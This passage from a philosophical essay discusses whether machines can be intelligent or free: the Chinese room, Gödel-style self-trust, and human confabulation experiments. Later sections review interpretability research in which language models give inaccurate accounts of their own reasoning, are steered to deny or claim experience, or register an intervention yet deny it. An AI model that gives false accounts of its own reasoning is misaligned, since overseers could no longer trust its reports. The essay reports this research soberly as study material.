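which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, usually put at around 10^80. So if a real machine converses well on any subject for an hour, it is not using such a table, and its performance is good evidence that it does something more intelligent. But this does not rescue the definition. Block needed only to show that something with the right behaviour *could* lack intelligence, and a machine that is physically impossible may be enough to show that two concepts differ. Someone might still deny that a machine which repeats what its programmers wrote is really responding to anybody, in which case its behaviour was never the right kind. That seems to concede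 most of Block's point, because we can tell that the machine is only repeating them by finding out how it produces its replies.

If a judge asks the machine whether it thought of its last answer by itself, it will print whatever reply its programmers considered sensible. "Yes, just now" would be false and "No, I looked it up" would be true, but neither reply would depend on whether the machine had actually been thinking. The machine therefore has no belief, true or false, about its own intelligence.

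### Searle's room

Block's objection would not apply to a machine that worked out its replies in the right way, but Searle's (1980) argument in *Minds, brains, and programs* is meant to apply to every program. His immediate target was a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about stories. If a man in a story is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying, readers conclude that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's program could draw such conclusions because it contained general information about restaurants. Some researchers said it literally understood the stories.

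Searle imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English that tell him which characters to hand back when he receives others, identifying them only by shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, the rules a program, and the characters he hands back answers. He gets so good at following the rules that his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running the program would do, without understanding a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

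Searle held that only a machine could think, because he regarded brains as machines with the causal powers to produce understanding.

Most critics of Searle's Chinese room argument make what he called the systems reply. They say that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored characters, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. Searle also found it absurd that adding bits of paper to a man who doesn't understand Chinese could create something that does.

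Having the man memorise the rules doesn't settle whether the system understands Chinese. His failure to understand it shows that nothing in him does only if he must understand whatever a part of him understands. A computer running a chess program inside a simulation of an older computer shows how this assumption can fail. The chess program contains the rules of chess and rates positions, but the program simulating the older computer does neither. Searle considered the suggestion that the man might contain two subsystems, one for each language, and replied that the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. But that is what the man knows about the symbols, and the question was whether he and the subsystem know the same things. Searle was right, however, that good answers alone don't prove that the system understands, since whether they are enough is what he was disputing. His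 critics need some further reason to think that it does.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* also lists a reply that would put the program in a robot. A camera and an arm would connect the symbols with the things they stand for, as the chess robot's camera connects its symbol for the bishop with the bishop. Searle replied that the camera would only deliver more symbols to the man in the room. This is true of the man but less clearly true of the robot, whose symbol for the bishop changes when someone moves the bishop.

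Suppose someone passes a note into the room with the Chinese for "Are you intelligent?", and the man passes back the Chinese for "Yes, fairly." The man is fairly intelligent, but he doesn't know that he has said so. If the systems reply is right, something else in the room may have made the claim and meant it. If Searle is right, nobody has made the claim, so the answer is neither sincere nor a lie. Searle could still allow that the room is intelligent in our sense, because it uses information to answer new questions well. A system could therefore meet our definition of intelligence without being able to believe that it does.

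### The reasoner who trusts itself

Suppose that a machine can have beliefs and that it reasons perfectly. There is still one flattering belief about itself that it can't safely hold. The logician Raymond Smullyan showed this in *Forever Undecided* (1987) with puzzles set on an island where every inhabitant is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. A visitor meets a native who says, "You will never believe that I am a knight."

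Let k stand for "the native is a knight", and let Bp mean that the visitor believes p at some time. If the native is a knight, his statement is true and the visitor will never believe k. If he is a knave, his statement is false and the visitor will believe k at some time. So k is true if and only if Bk is false.

To get any further, as *Forever Undecided* points out, we need to make assumptions about the visitor:

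- It sooner or later believes everything that follows logically from what it believes.
- If it ever believes something, it also believes that it believes it.
- It knows both of these facts about itself.
- It believes the rules of the island, and it knows what the native said.

Now add that the visitor believes in its own consistency, meaning that it is sure it will never believe both a statement and its denial. It can then reason as follows:

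```
1.  k ↔ not Bk               the native's statement and the rules
2.  Bk → B(Bk)               if I believe k, I will know that I do
3.  Bk → B(not Bk)           if I believe k, I will infer "not Bk" from 1
4.  Bk → I am inconsistent   from 2 and 3
5.  I am consistent          belief in its own consistency
6.  not Bk                   from 4 and 5
7.  k                        from 1 and 6
```

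By line 7 the visitor believes that the native is a knight, so it also believes that it believes this, which is Bk. But at line 6 it concluded that it would never believe this, so it now believes both Bk and its denial. The visitor's belief in its own consistency has therefore made it inconsistent.

Without line 5, the visitor can conclude only that "if I am consistent, he is a knight", which is true and does not make the visitor inconsistent. A listener could add that the visitor is in fact consistent and conclude that the native is a knight, without becoming inconsistent either. The only other way for the visitor to avoid inconsistency is to give up the rules and decide that the native is neither a knight nor a knave.

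Kurt Gödel's theorems of 1931 have the same structure, with proof in place of belief. A formal theory that includes enough arithmetic contains a sentence that the theory proves equivalent to the statement that it can't prove that sentence. The sentence corresponds to the native's remark. The visitor could give up the rules of the island, but the theory can't give up the equivalence, because it proves it. *Forever Undecided* states Gödel's first theorem for systems of belief. A consistent system of this sort can't prove the sentence, and if it also never proves that it can prove something it can't, it can't prove the sentence's denial either. The second theorem, which corresponds to what happened to the visitor, is that such a theory can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent and a machine could in principle list its axioms.

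Some people have taken results like these to show that human minds are superior to machines. Turing considered a version of this argument based on his own work, which showed that any given machine will answer some questions wrongly or not at all. He replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. People often give wrong answers too, and finding a question that one machine can't answer correctly does not make someone superior to all machines. The island example supports his reply, because none of its assumptions requires the visitor to be a machine, and a human who met them all would fall into the same contradiction.

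The visitor may still be consistent if it does not insist on believing that it is, and another reasoner with stronger assumptions may be able to prove its consistency. The argument also doesn't rule out a belief in one's own *ability*. Someone can correctly believe that they beat most players at their chess club while holding contradictory opinions about tax law. A sensible agent expects some of its beliefs to be mistaken, as a historian may stand by every sentence of her book and still apologise in the preface for the errors that remain. Real robots also don't draw all the consequences of what they believe. The visitor has to give up a guarantee that its reasoning will never lead it into contradiction, but few people who think themselves intelligent claim to have one.

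### Whether a system's estimate of itself can be accurate

A robot that believes it is good at chess can be right by luck, or because someone installed the belief. The belief is more interesting if the robot's estimate of its ability rises and falls with its actual ability. Researchers have tested this in large language models by asking them how likely they are to succeed at a task and then giving them the task.

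Such estimates can be inaccurate overall and still be informative. Suppose a system gives itself a 90% chance of solving each of fifty easy problems and solves forty, then gives itself a 70% chance on each of fifty hard ones and solves twenty. It was overconfident on both sets, with success rates of 80% and 40%, but it was right about which problems it was more likely to solve.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) that all the models they tested were overconfident, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would succeed at. On tasks with many steps, several became more overconfident as they went along. When shown their earlier failures, some models lowered their estimates and made better decisions about which tasks to attempt, but others did not.

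*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash et al., 2025) compared four chatbots with people on tasks that included trivia, predictions about American football and a drawing game like Pictionary. The chatbots' confidence was on the whole about as accurate as people's, or slightly more so, and both groups tended to be overconfident. The worst result was in the drawing game, where Google's Gemini predicted that it would recognise about ten of twenty sketches, recognised fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had recognised more than fourteen. People were better than the chatbots at adjusting their confidence after seeing how they had done.

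Developers have since replaced these models, so the results are a poor guide to the accuracy of the latest ones. But the results show that a programmed system's estimate of itself can be partly accurate, and that it can also be badly wrong about a particular task. Gemini's estimate after the drawing game fails the test we applied to the installed belief "I am free", because its performance had given it plenty of evidence and the estimate still moved in the wrong direction.

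A system can estimate its own abilities well without any special knowledge of itself. Long multiplications are harder than short ones for almost everybody, so the system or a stranger could predict many of its failures just by noticing which problems look difficult. One test for such knowledge would be to give a second model the same problems and the same record of the first model's results, then see which better predicts how the first will do. But the claim "I am good at this" can be true and well supported even if the second model predicts better. A tennis coach may know better than her player how he will do on clay, and he can still have good reason to think he will do well.

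## What people and language models say about choices fixed from outside

No test settles whether someone chose freely, but an experimenter who secretly influences a choice knows something about its causes that the chooser doesn't. She can ask the chooser about the choice and compare the answer with what she did.

### Magnetic pulses and moving fingers

Researchers can influence a choice by acting directly on the brain, using a coil held against the head to stimulate the cortex beneath it with a brief magnetic pulse. In *Focal transcranial magnetic stimulation and response bias in a forced-choice task*, Brasil-Neto, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (1992) asked healthy adults to extend an index finger when they heard the coil click, and to choose between left and right only after the click. When the pulse reached the motor area, which controls movement on the opposite side of the body, people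 more often moved the hand on that opposite side. This happened mainly when they responded in less than 200 milliseconds. Slower responses showed no bias, and neither did responses to pulses aimed at the front of the brain or away from the head. The participants did not notice the bias, and Brasil-Neto and colleagues concluded that an outside influence could affect how people prepare a movement without disturbing their sense of willing it.

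Mark Hallett, one of the team, later tried to repeat the result with two other researchers and failed. Sohn, Kaelin-Lang and Hallett (2003), in *The effect of transcranial magnetic stimulation on movement selection*, pointed out that the first team had moved the coil to each position before firing it, so participants knew which side the pulse would come from. In that experiment, very fast responses had made up only 7% of the responses to motor stimulation. In the new experiment, six people sat with a coil on each side of the head and could not tell which would fire. They chose the hand opposite the coil 45% of the time when the pulse reached the brain and 47% of the time when the coil fired into the air. Among the fastest responses, they chose that hand about 45% of the time in both conditions. Two more experiments, one with a different coil and one with stronger pulses, also found no effect.

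Hallett tried again with a weak electric current. In *Dual-hemispheric transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) over primary motor cortex*, Thirugnanasambandam, Contreras-Castro and Hallett (2019) found no overall change in which hand people moved, but they had usable data from only ten people and calculated that a proper test would need 23.

A pilot study with seventeen people did find an effect. In *Alterations in Brain Activity Induced by Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, Lawson, Spivak and colleagues (2023) used slow pulses to dampen the motor cortex on one side for five minutes. Participants then chose between pairs of nearly identical pictures of objects such as paper clips, pressing a key with the left hand for the left picture or the right hand for the right one. They chose the left picture in 356 of 595 trials after pulses to the area that controls the right hand, and the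 right picture in 347 of 595 after pulses to the area that controls the left. They gave colour, size or shape as reasons about as often as after sham stimulation, and were "not sure" no more often. The sound of the coil came from one side, and the researchers could not rule out that this influenced the choices. They also did not ask participants whether they had felt free.

There is some evidence that magnetic stimulation can change which hand people use without their noticing, but the best-known result failed under better controls. Card tricks are a better example of how people can feel free while somebody else determines what they choose.

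### The card the magician wanted

Magicians call it a force when they lead a spectator to a particular card while letting her think she could have had any. Olson, Amlani and colleagues tested one on people in the streets and universities of Vancouver in *Influencing choice without awareness* (2015). Jay Olson, a researcher and professional magician, flipped through a deck in about half a second and asked each person to choose a card by glancing at it. He let one card show for longer than the others, and it was probably the only one anybody could see clearly. He then asked which card the person had chosen, and whether the choice had felt free or as if he had influenced it.

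Of 105 people, 103 took the card the experimenter wanted them to take, and 93 of those said they had felt free. The researchers asked 61 of the 103 why they had chosen that card. Thirty-two said they had no reason, eleven said it was the only card they had seen clearly, and eight said it had stood out. The other ten gave wrong explanations, most of which mentioned the card's bright colour, even when the card was black. Giving an untrue explanation of one's own behaviour and believing it is called confabulation.

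These answers bear on Spinoza's claim that people feel free because they do not know what causes their choices. Only ten of the 103 people said they had not felt free, so at least 22 of the 32 who could give no reason for their choice must have said they had. They did not take their ignorance as a sign that something might have influenced them. But by the same arithmetic, at least nine of the nineteen who said that the card was the only clear one, or that it stood out, also said they had felt free. Knowing roughly why they had chosen the card did not take away that impression, although they may not have realised that the magician had arranged it.

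The question also limits what participants could have meant by "free". Olson asked them whether they had freely chosen any card or he had influenced their choice. Those who answered "free" were wrong about his influence, but they had not claimed that their choice was uncaused. Some participants said afterwards that they had felt nervous and under pressure, which might have made them more willing to please him. The researchers varied his manner and clothes and sometimes had an assistant ask the questions, but the results stayed much the same.

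The force is much weaker away from a live performer. In one experiment, 43 people watched rapid sequences of cards on a computer, with one card shown for about three times as long as the others. They chose that card 30% of the time. Shalom and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing in Freedom or Forced to Choose?*, had earlier shown people films of a magician flipping through cards. Viewers chose the card with the longest exposure in 21% of trials, compared with about 2% expected by chance. In the live version of that experiment, according to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*, people felt just as free when the magician had forced their choice as when they had really made it themselves. Another force relies on a card's position in a row. In *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, 52% of participants took the third card from the left, close to an earlier result.

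The magician experiment shows that people can miss a particular influence on a choice and sincerely deny it. The Blums' machine would make the same mistake if an operator inserted a suggestion among its own. The magician controls which card someone picks, but not whether she stops to watch, whether she tells him the truth about her card or what she does afterwards. His success is also no evidence that her other choices have causes that fix them. If determinism is true, someone who picks a card with no magician present is just as determined as someone who falls for the trick.

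The trick is also a poor model of a determined chess player in one way. The spectator has little reason to prefer the ten of hearts to the two of clubs, whereas the robot castles because it compared its possible moves and favoured castling. An influence that works on the spectator's choice might fail when the chooser has reasons to prefer one option.

### Taking credit for what one did not do

The robot's other sentence, "I worked that out myself", is about where a choice came from. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested how well people know where their choices come from by changing the result of a choice after they made it. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants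 the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

Participants noticed the exchange at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Even with unlimited time to look at two dissimilar faces, they noticed no more than 27% of the exchanges. They showed as much confidence, detail and feeling in explaining choices they had not made as in explaining those they had. Some praised features that only the rejected face had. Others gave what must have been their original reason, such as one who said "because she smiled" about a photograph of a solemn woman. The explanations therefore mixed invention with accurate memory, and usually nobody could tell from the wording which was which.

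Johansson and his colleagues called this choice blindness, and other researchers have found it many times. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists replications involving consumer preferences, moral decisions and reports of medical symptoms. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports that participants in Singapore who did a computer version noticed 16.9% of the exchanges at the time. Johansson and his colleagues (2013) later found that people who had accepted a face they first rejected were more likely to choose it when they saw the pair again.

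A participant who notices the exchange may say nothing because she is confused or too polite to accuse the experimenter of a mistake. She is not confabulating, and if she then invents a reason for the choice, she is insincere. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from people's pupils and behaviour that they register some exchanges without reporting them. The number of sincere explanations is therefore less certain than the low rate of detection suggests.

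People can also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people very confidently rejected the outcome they had wanted when they had reached it by the wrong movement. They seem to have judged whether the outcome was theirs partly by whether their hand had moved as they intended.

In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley proposed that people always infer whether they caused an action and never perceive it directly. They reported an experiment in which a participant and the researchers' accomplice shared a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor around a screen full of pictures of objects, and stopped when they heard music. The participant's headphones also played words, some of which named objects on the screen. In some trials the accomplice secretly made the cursor stop on a particular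 object. The participant then rated the stop from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop"). Participants claimed more intention for these forced stops if they had heard the object's name a few seconds before the stop than if they had heard it half a minute before or just afterwards.

Wegner and Wheatley concluded that people feel they have willed an act when they had a thought about it just beforehand, the thought matched the act, and they were aware of no other cause. Nahmias (2005) notes that this applies David Hume's account of how we perceive causes in general to our own actions. The last condition also supplies the assumption Spinoza's stone lacked, that it would know about any other cause. If Wegner and Wheatley are right, people routinely make that assumption, but only about whether something else caused the act, not about whether the act had causes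 at all.

The ratings do not show a strong illusion. *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* reports that participants gave an average rating of only 56 even when the accomplice let them stop the cursor themselves. They apparently regarded every stop as a joint action, and a participant who gave a middling rating to a stop the accomplice forced may have been reporting only that her own hand was on the board. Later support for the theory seems to have come from different experiments rather than exact replications of this one. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* describes one in which people felt some control over another person's arm movements after hearing words that matched the movements. The same review notes that inference alone does not easily explain the role of the brain's predictions of what a movement will feel like.

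Wegner went on to argue that the experience of conscious will alerts us to the actions that are probably ours but does not cause them. *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism* replies that alerting someone has an effect on them. If a woman says "I'm about to leave" because she is aware of intending to, her awareness is one of the causes of what she says. A sincere report of an intention requires this kind of causation, and the cursor experiment does not show that it never happens.

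### What people take a free choice to be

If people believe that their choices have no sufficient causes, then a determined agent who shares that belief is wrong, as van Inwagen holds. In *Phenomenal Abilities* (2013), Oisin Deery, Matt Bedke and Shaun Nichols investigated whether people do believe this. They asked people to attend to what it is like to choose between options, described determinism to them, and asked whether the two were consistent. People tended to answer that determinism was not consistent with their experience of being able to choose either way.

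Compatibilists can accept that people give this answer without accepting that it describes their experience correctly. The philosopher Terry Horgan distinguishes not experiencing a choice as caused from experiencing it as *un*caused. He thinks people are poor at telling these apart by introspection, and that those who report the second may only have the first. Leibniz made much the same point about the compass needle. Nahmias and others have found that many people take determinism to mean that their own thoughts and wants make no difference to what they do. Someone who understood determinism this way would be right that what she had in mind conflicts with her experience of choosing, but she would not have shown that determinism itself does.

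The confabulation experiments give some support to the compatibilists. People who can't tell that they are explaining the wrong choice may not be reliable about what an experience implies philosophically. But this also weakens the testimony of anyone who reports that his experience of choosing fits determinism.

Whether people would accept a robot's claim to be free seems to depend on whether they think it has feelings. In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?* (2020), Nahmias, Corey Allen and Bradley Loveall described humanoid robots with various abilities and asked people what they thought of them. People who attributed conscious feelings to a robot, especially emotions, were more willing to say that it had free will. The researchers suggest that this is because only a being with feelings can care about what happens to it. That was also Rosenberg's complaint about ELIZA. A spectator with this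 view would reject the chess robot's claim because nothing matters to the robot, and would reject it just as firmly if the robot's moves depended on chance. Surveys like this can't establish whether people are right about what a free agent requires.

### Why a language model's word is weak evidence

The chess robot can say only two sentences, but a large language model can discuss its freedom at length. Developers train such a model on text written mostly by people, who often describe themselves as deciding, hesitating and changing their minds. A model that learned only to continue such text would produce "I could have chosen differently" in the right places whether or not it had any belief about itself. The developers then train it to answer as a character, usually a helpful assistant. If they reward modest answers, it will tend to say that it is only a program and has no free will. This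 denial is no better evidence of what the model believes than the claim to freedom, since training could produce either one whatever the model believed.

A language model may have beliefs about itself even though it learned to talk about choices from people, since children learn this way too. But a child's words come to depend on what she is doing, and we can check this. A model's words could come from a belief, from imitation or from the character it has learned to play, and more conversation will not easily show which.

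Small interventions can change what language models claim about themselves. In one method, called steering, researchers find a pattern in a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) that goes with a certain topic or manner, and add more of it. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) applied this to three small models that rated how much of a mind they had, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their average rating was 2.18. It rose by 2.57 points when the researchers disabled an effect of the models' safety training, and by 4.76 when they steered the models towards claiming consciousness. The original form of the questionnaire covers free will as well as consciousness, intentions and emotions, so this is one of the few results that come close to a claim of freedom. But the average does not show how much the models' claims to free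 will changed.

*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes a more surprising effect in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The model almost always said that it had experiences when the researchers suppressed features in its activations related to deception and role-play, but denied this at length when they strengthened those features, with sentences such as "I am a program designed to process and respond to input".

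The pattern that the researchers label "deception" may have several functions, and suppressing it might only have made the model more inclined to say yes to such questions. The result therefore doesn't establish that the denials are lies, or that the model tells the truth when it cannot deceive. The denial is also a bad argument, because a program that had experiences would still be a program. The format of a conversation may also affect the answers. *As a Language Model* (2026) reports that the chat template, the hidden markers that separate a user's words from the model's, switches the voice in which a model refers to itself, and that steering reproduces the change.

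### Whether the report depends on what it describes

A better approach is to find out what happened inside the model and compare it with the model's own account. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the answer's rough size, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

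That is the textbook explanation of addition, but the model had done this sum differently. Much like the people who explained a black card by its bright colour, the model gave the sort of reason that people usually give. Whether it confabulated in the full sense depends on whether it believed its explanation. If it did, it was still right that it had worked out the answer, and wrong only about how.

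Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested in 2025 whether a model can ever report its own states correctly, and described the results in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He recorded the pattern of activations that went with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then told the model that he might plant a "thought" in its activations, planted the pattern in some trials and not in others, and asked whether it noticed anything. Sometimes the model said it did and named the right concept. In the best cases it said so immediately, before it had written anything, such as a remark about shouting, from which it could have inferred the concept as a reader could.

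Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected about 20% of the planted concepts and almost never reported one that was not there, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). Even a correct report could include made-up details. Lindsey thinks a model may have been embellishing when it described the planted thought as overly intense or standing out unnaturally, probably because his prompt had suggested such language. The people who defended the wrong photograph also mixed accurate memories with invented ones.

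Several later studies found the effect in models that anyone can download. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* mentions one in which a little extra training let models detect up to 95.5% of interventions and name 71.2% of concepts they had not met in training. Models can therefore learn to make such reports, but a developer could also train a model to make false ones. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that a model may register an intervention and still deny it. When the researchers intervened, the model's probabilities for possible answers changed, but it usually still answered no.

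Some of these detections may have a simpler explanation. *Latent Introspection* discusses evidence that models which notice a planted concept cannot reliably distinguish it from an equally strange change to the text they are reading. They may be detecting that something is unusual without detecting that it is in their own activations.

Another of Lindsey's tests bears more directly on the claim "I worked that out myself". He inserted an irrelevant word into the model's answer, as if the model had written it, and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually said the word was an accident. But if he also added the word's concept to the model's activations at an earlier point in the conversation, the model more often said it had intended the word, and sometimes gave a reason.

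The model made much the same mistake as the people with the headphones. They claimed more responsibility for a stop that somebody else had made if they had just been thinking of the object, and the model claimed a word that somebody else had written if its earlier activations matched the word. A model that had merely learned to claim its answers as its own would have accepted the inserted word whether or not the activations matched. This one seems to have relied on some trace of what it had been about to say, and went wrong because Lindsey had altered that trace.

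Two other results from 2026 show that a model's report can depend on its state but can also fail to match it. *Don't Ask* (2026) had models rate their own states numerically while those states were being steered. In 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, the rating moved significantly in the expected direction. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) gave the model OLMo-2-32B a tool that removed any steering. Under strong steering towards a negative state, the model used the tool on about 35% of its turns, compared with 4 to 5% under positive steering and about 7% under random steering. Yet it could use the tool and, in the same turn, write that as an AI it had no personal experiences. If its behaviour shows that it preferred one state to another, its words did not report this, and we would judge a person in a similar position mainly by what she did.

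Most of this research is about experience or internal states. Little if any of it has tested whether a model that claims to be free believes it, so it can show only what sort of test might work.

### What would show that a machine means it

Researchers could adapt the test with the bolted arm and the outside operator to language models. Suppose a model chooses between two delivery routes, and in some trials its own comparison decides. In others, the researchers insert the choice into its answer, steer it towards one route, or send the van down the route it didn't choose. Each time they ask whether the choice was up to the model. Its answers are informative if it says yes mostly when its own comparison decided, and if it also says no under kinds of interference that were absent from its training. A model could still pass by noticing that some answers look odd, as Lindsey's critics suspect.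 The researchers should therefore include some interference that leads to the sensible route the model would have chosen anyway.

Researchers could also look for an internal state that represents the two routes as open to the model, and change it directly. Removing it should stop the model from saying that it has a choice and from comparing the routes, since a belief that one has options ought to affect more than what one says about them. *Don't Ask* tested how changing other states affected what a model said. Behaviour needs testing too, because what the model with the reset tool said did not match what it did.

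A sincere claim should also stay the same when things unrelated to its truth change. If a model answers that it is free when the user hopes so, answers that it isn't when the user is sceptical, and gives a different answer when someone alters the chat template, it is probably fitting its answer to its audience. The chess robot's technician could produce the same pattern with two recordings. Consistency alone is weaker evidence, because a developer can train a model to give everyone the same answer.

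Researchers could run a more ambitious test by training a model on text without any discussion of free will or remarks about having a choice, then checking whether it describes its own options as open. If it did, it could not simply be repeating what people say. But such remarks are so common that it would be hard to remove them all. A negative result would also mean little, because a model trained without those words might be unable to say its options were open even if it believed they were.

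Passing all of these tests would be good evidence that the machine believed what it said, and was therefore sincere, to someone who thinks that a belief is a state with the right connections to evidence, action and other beliefs. It would not satisfy someone who thinks that belief requires feeling. The machine could still be wrong about what had caused its choice. Ninety-three of the people who took the card Olson had led them to failed a simple version of the first test, because they said that they had chosen freely. We do not conclude that they had no belief about their choice or were only repeating what people say. They had no way to notice what he had done, so a machine's failure to notice an equally well-hidden influence should not count against its sincerity either.
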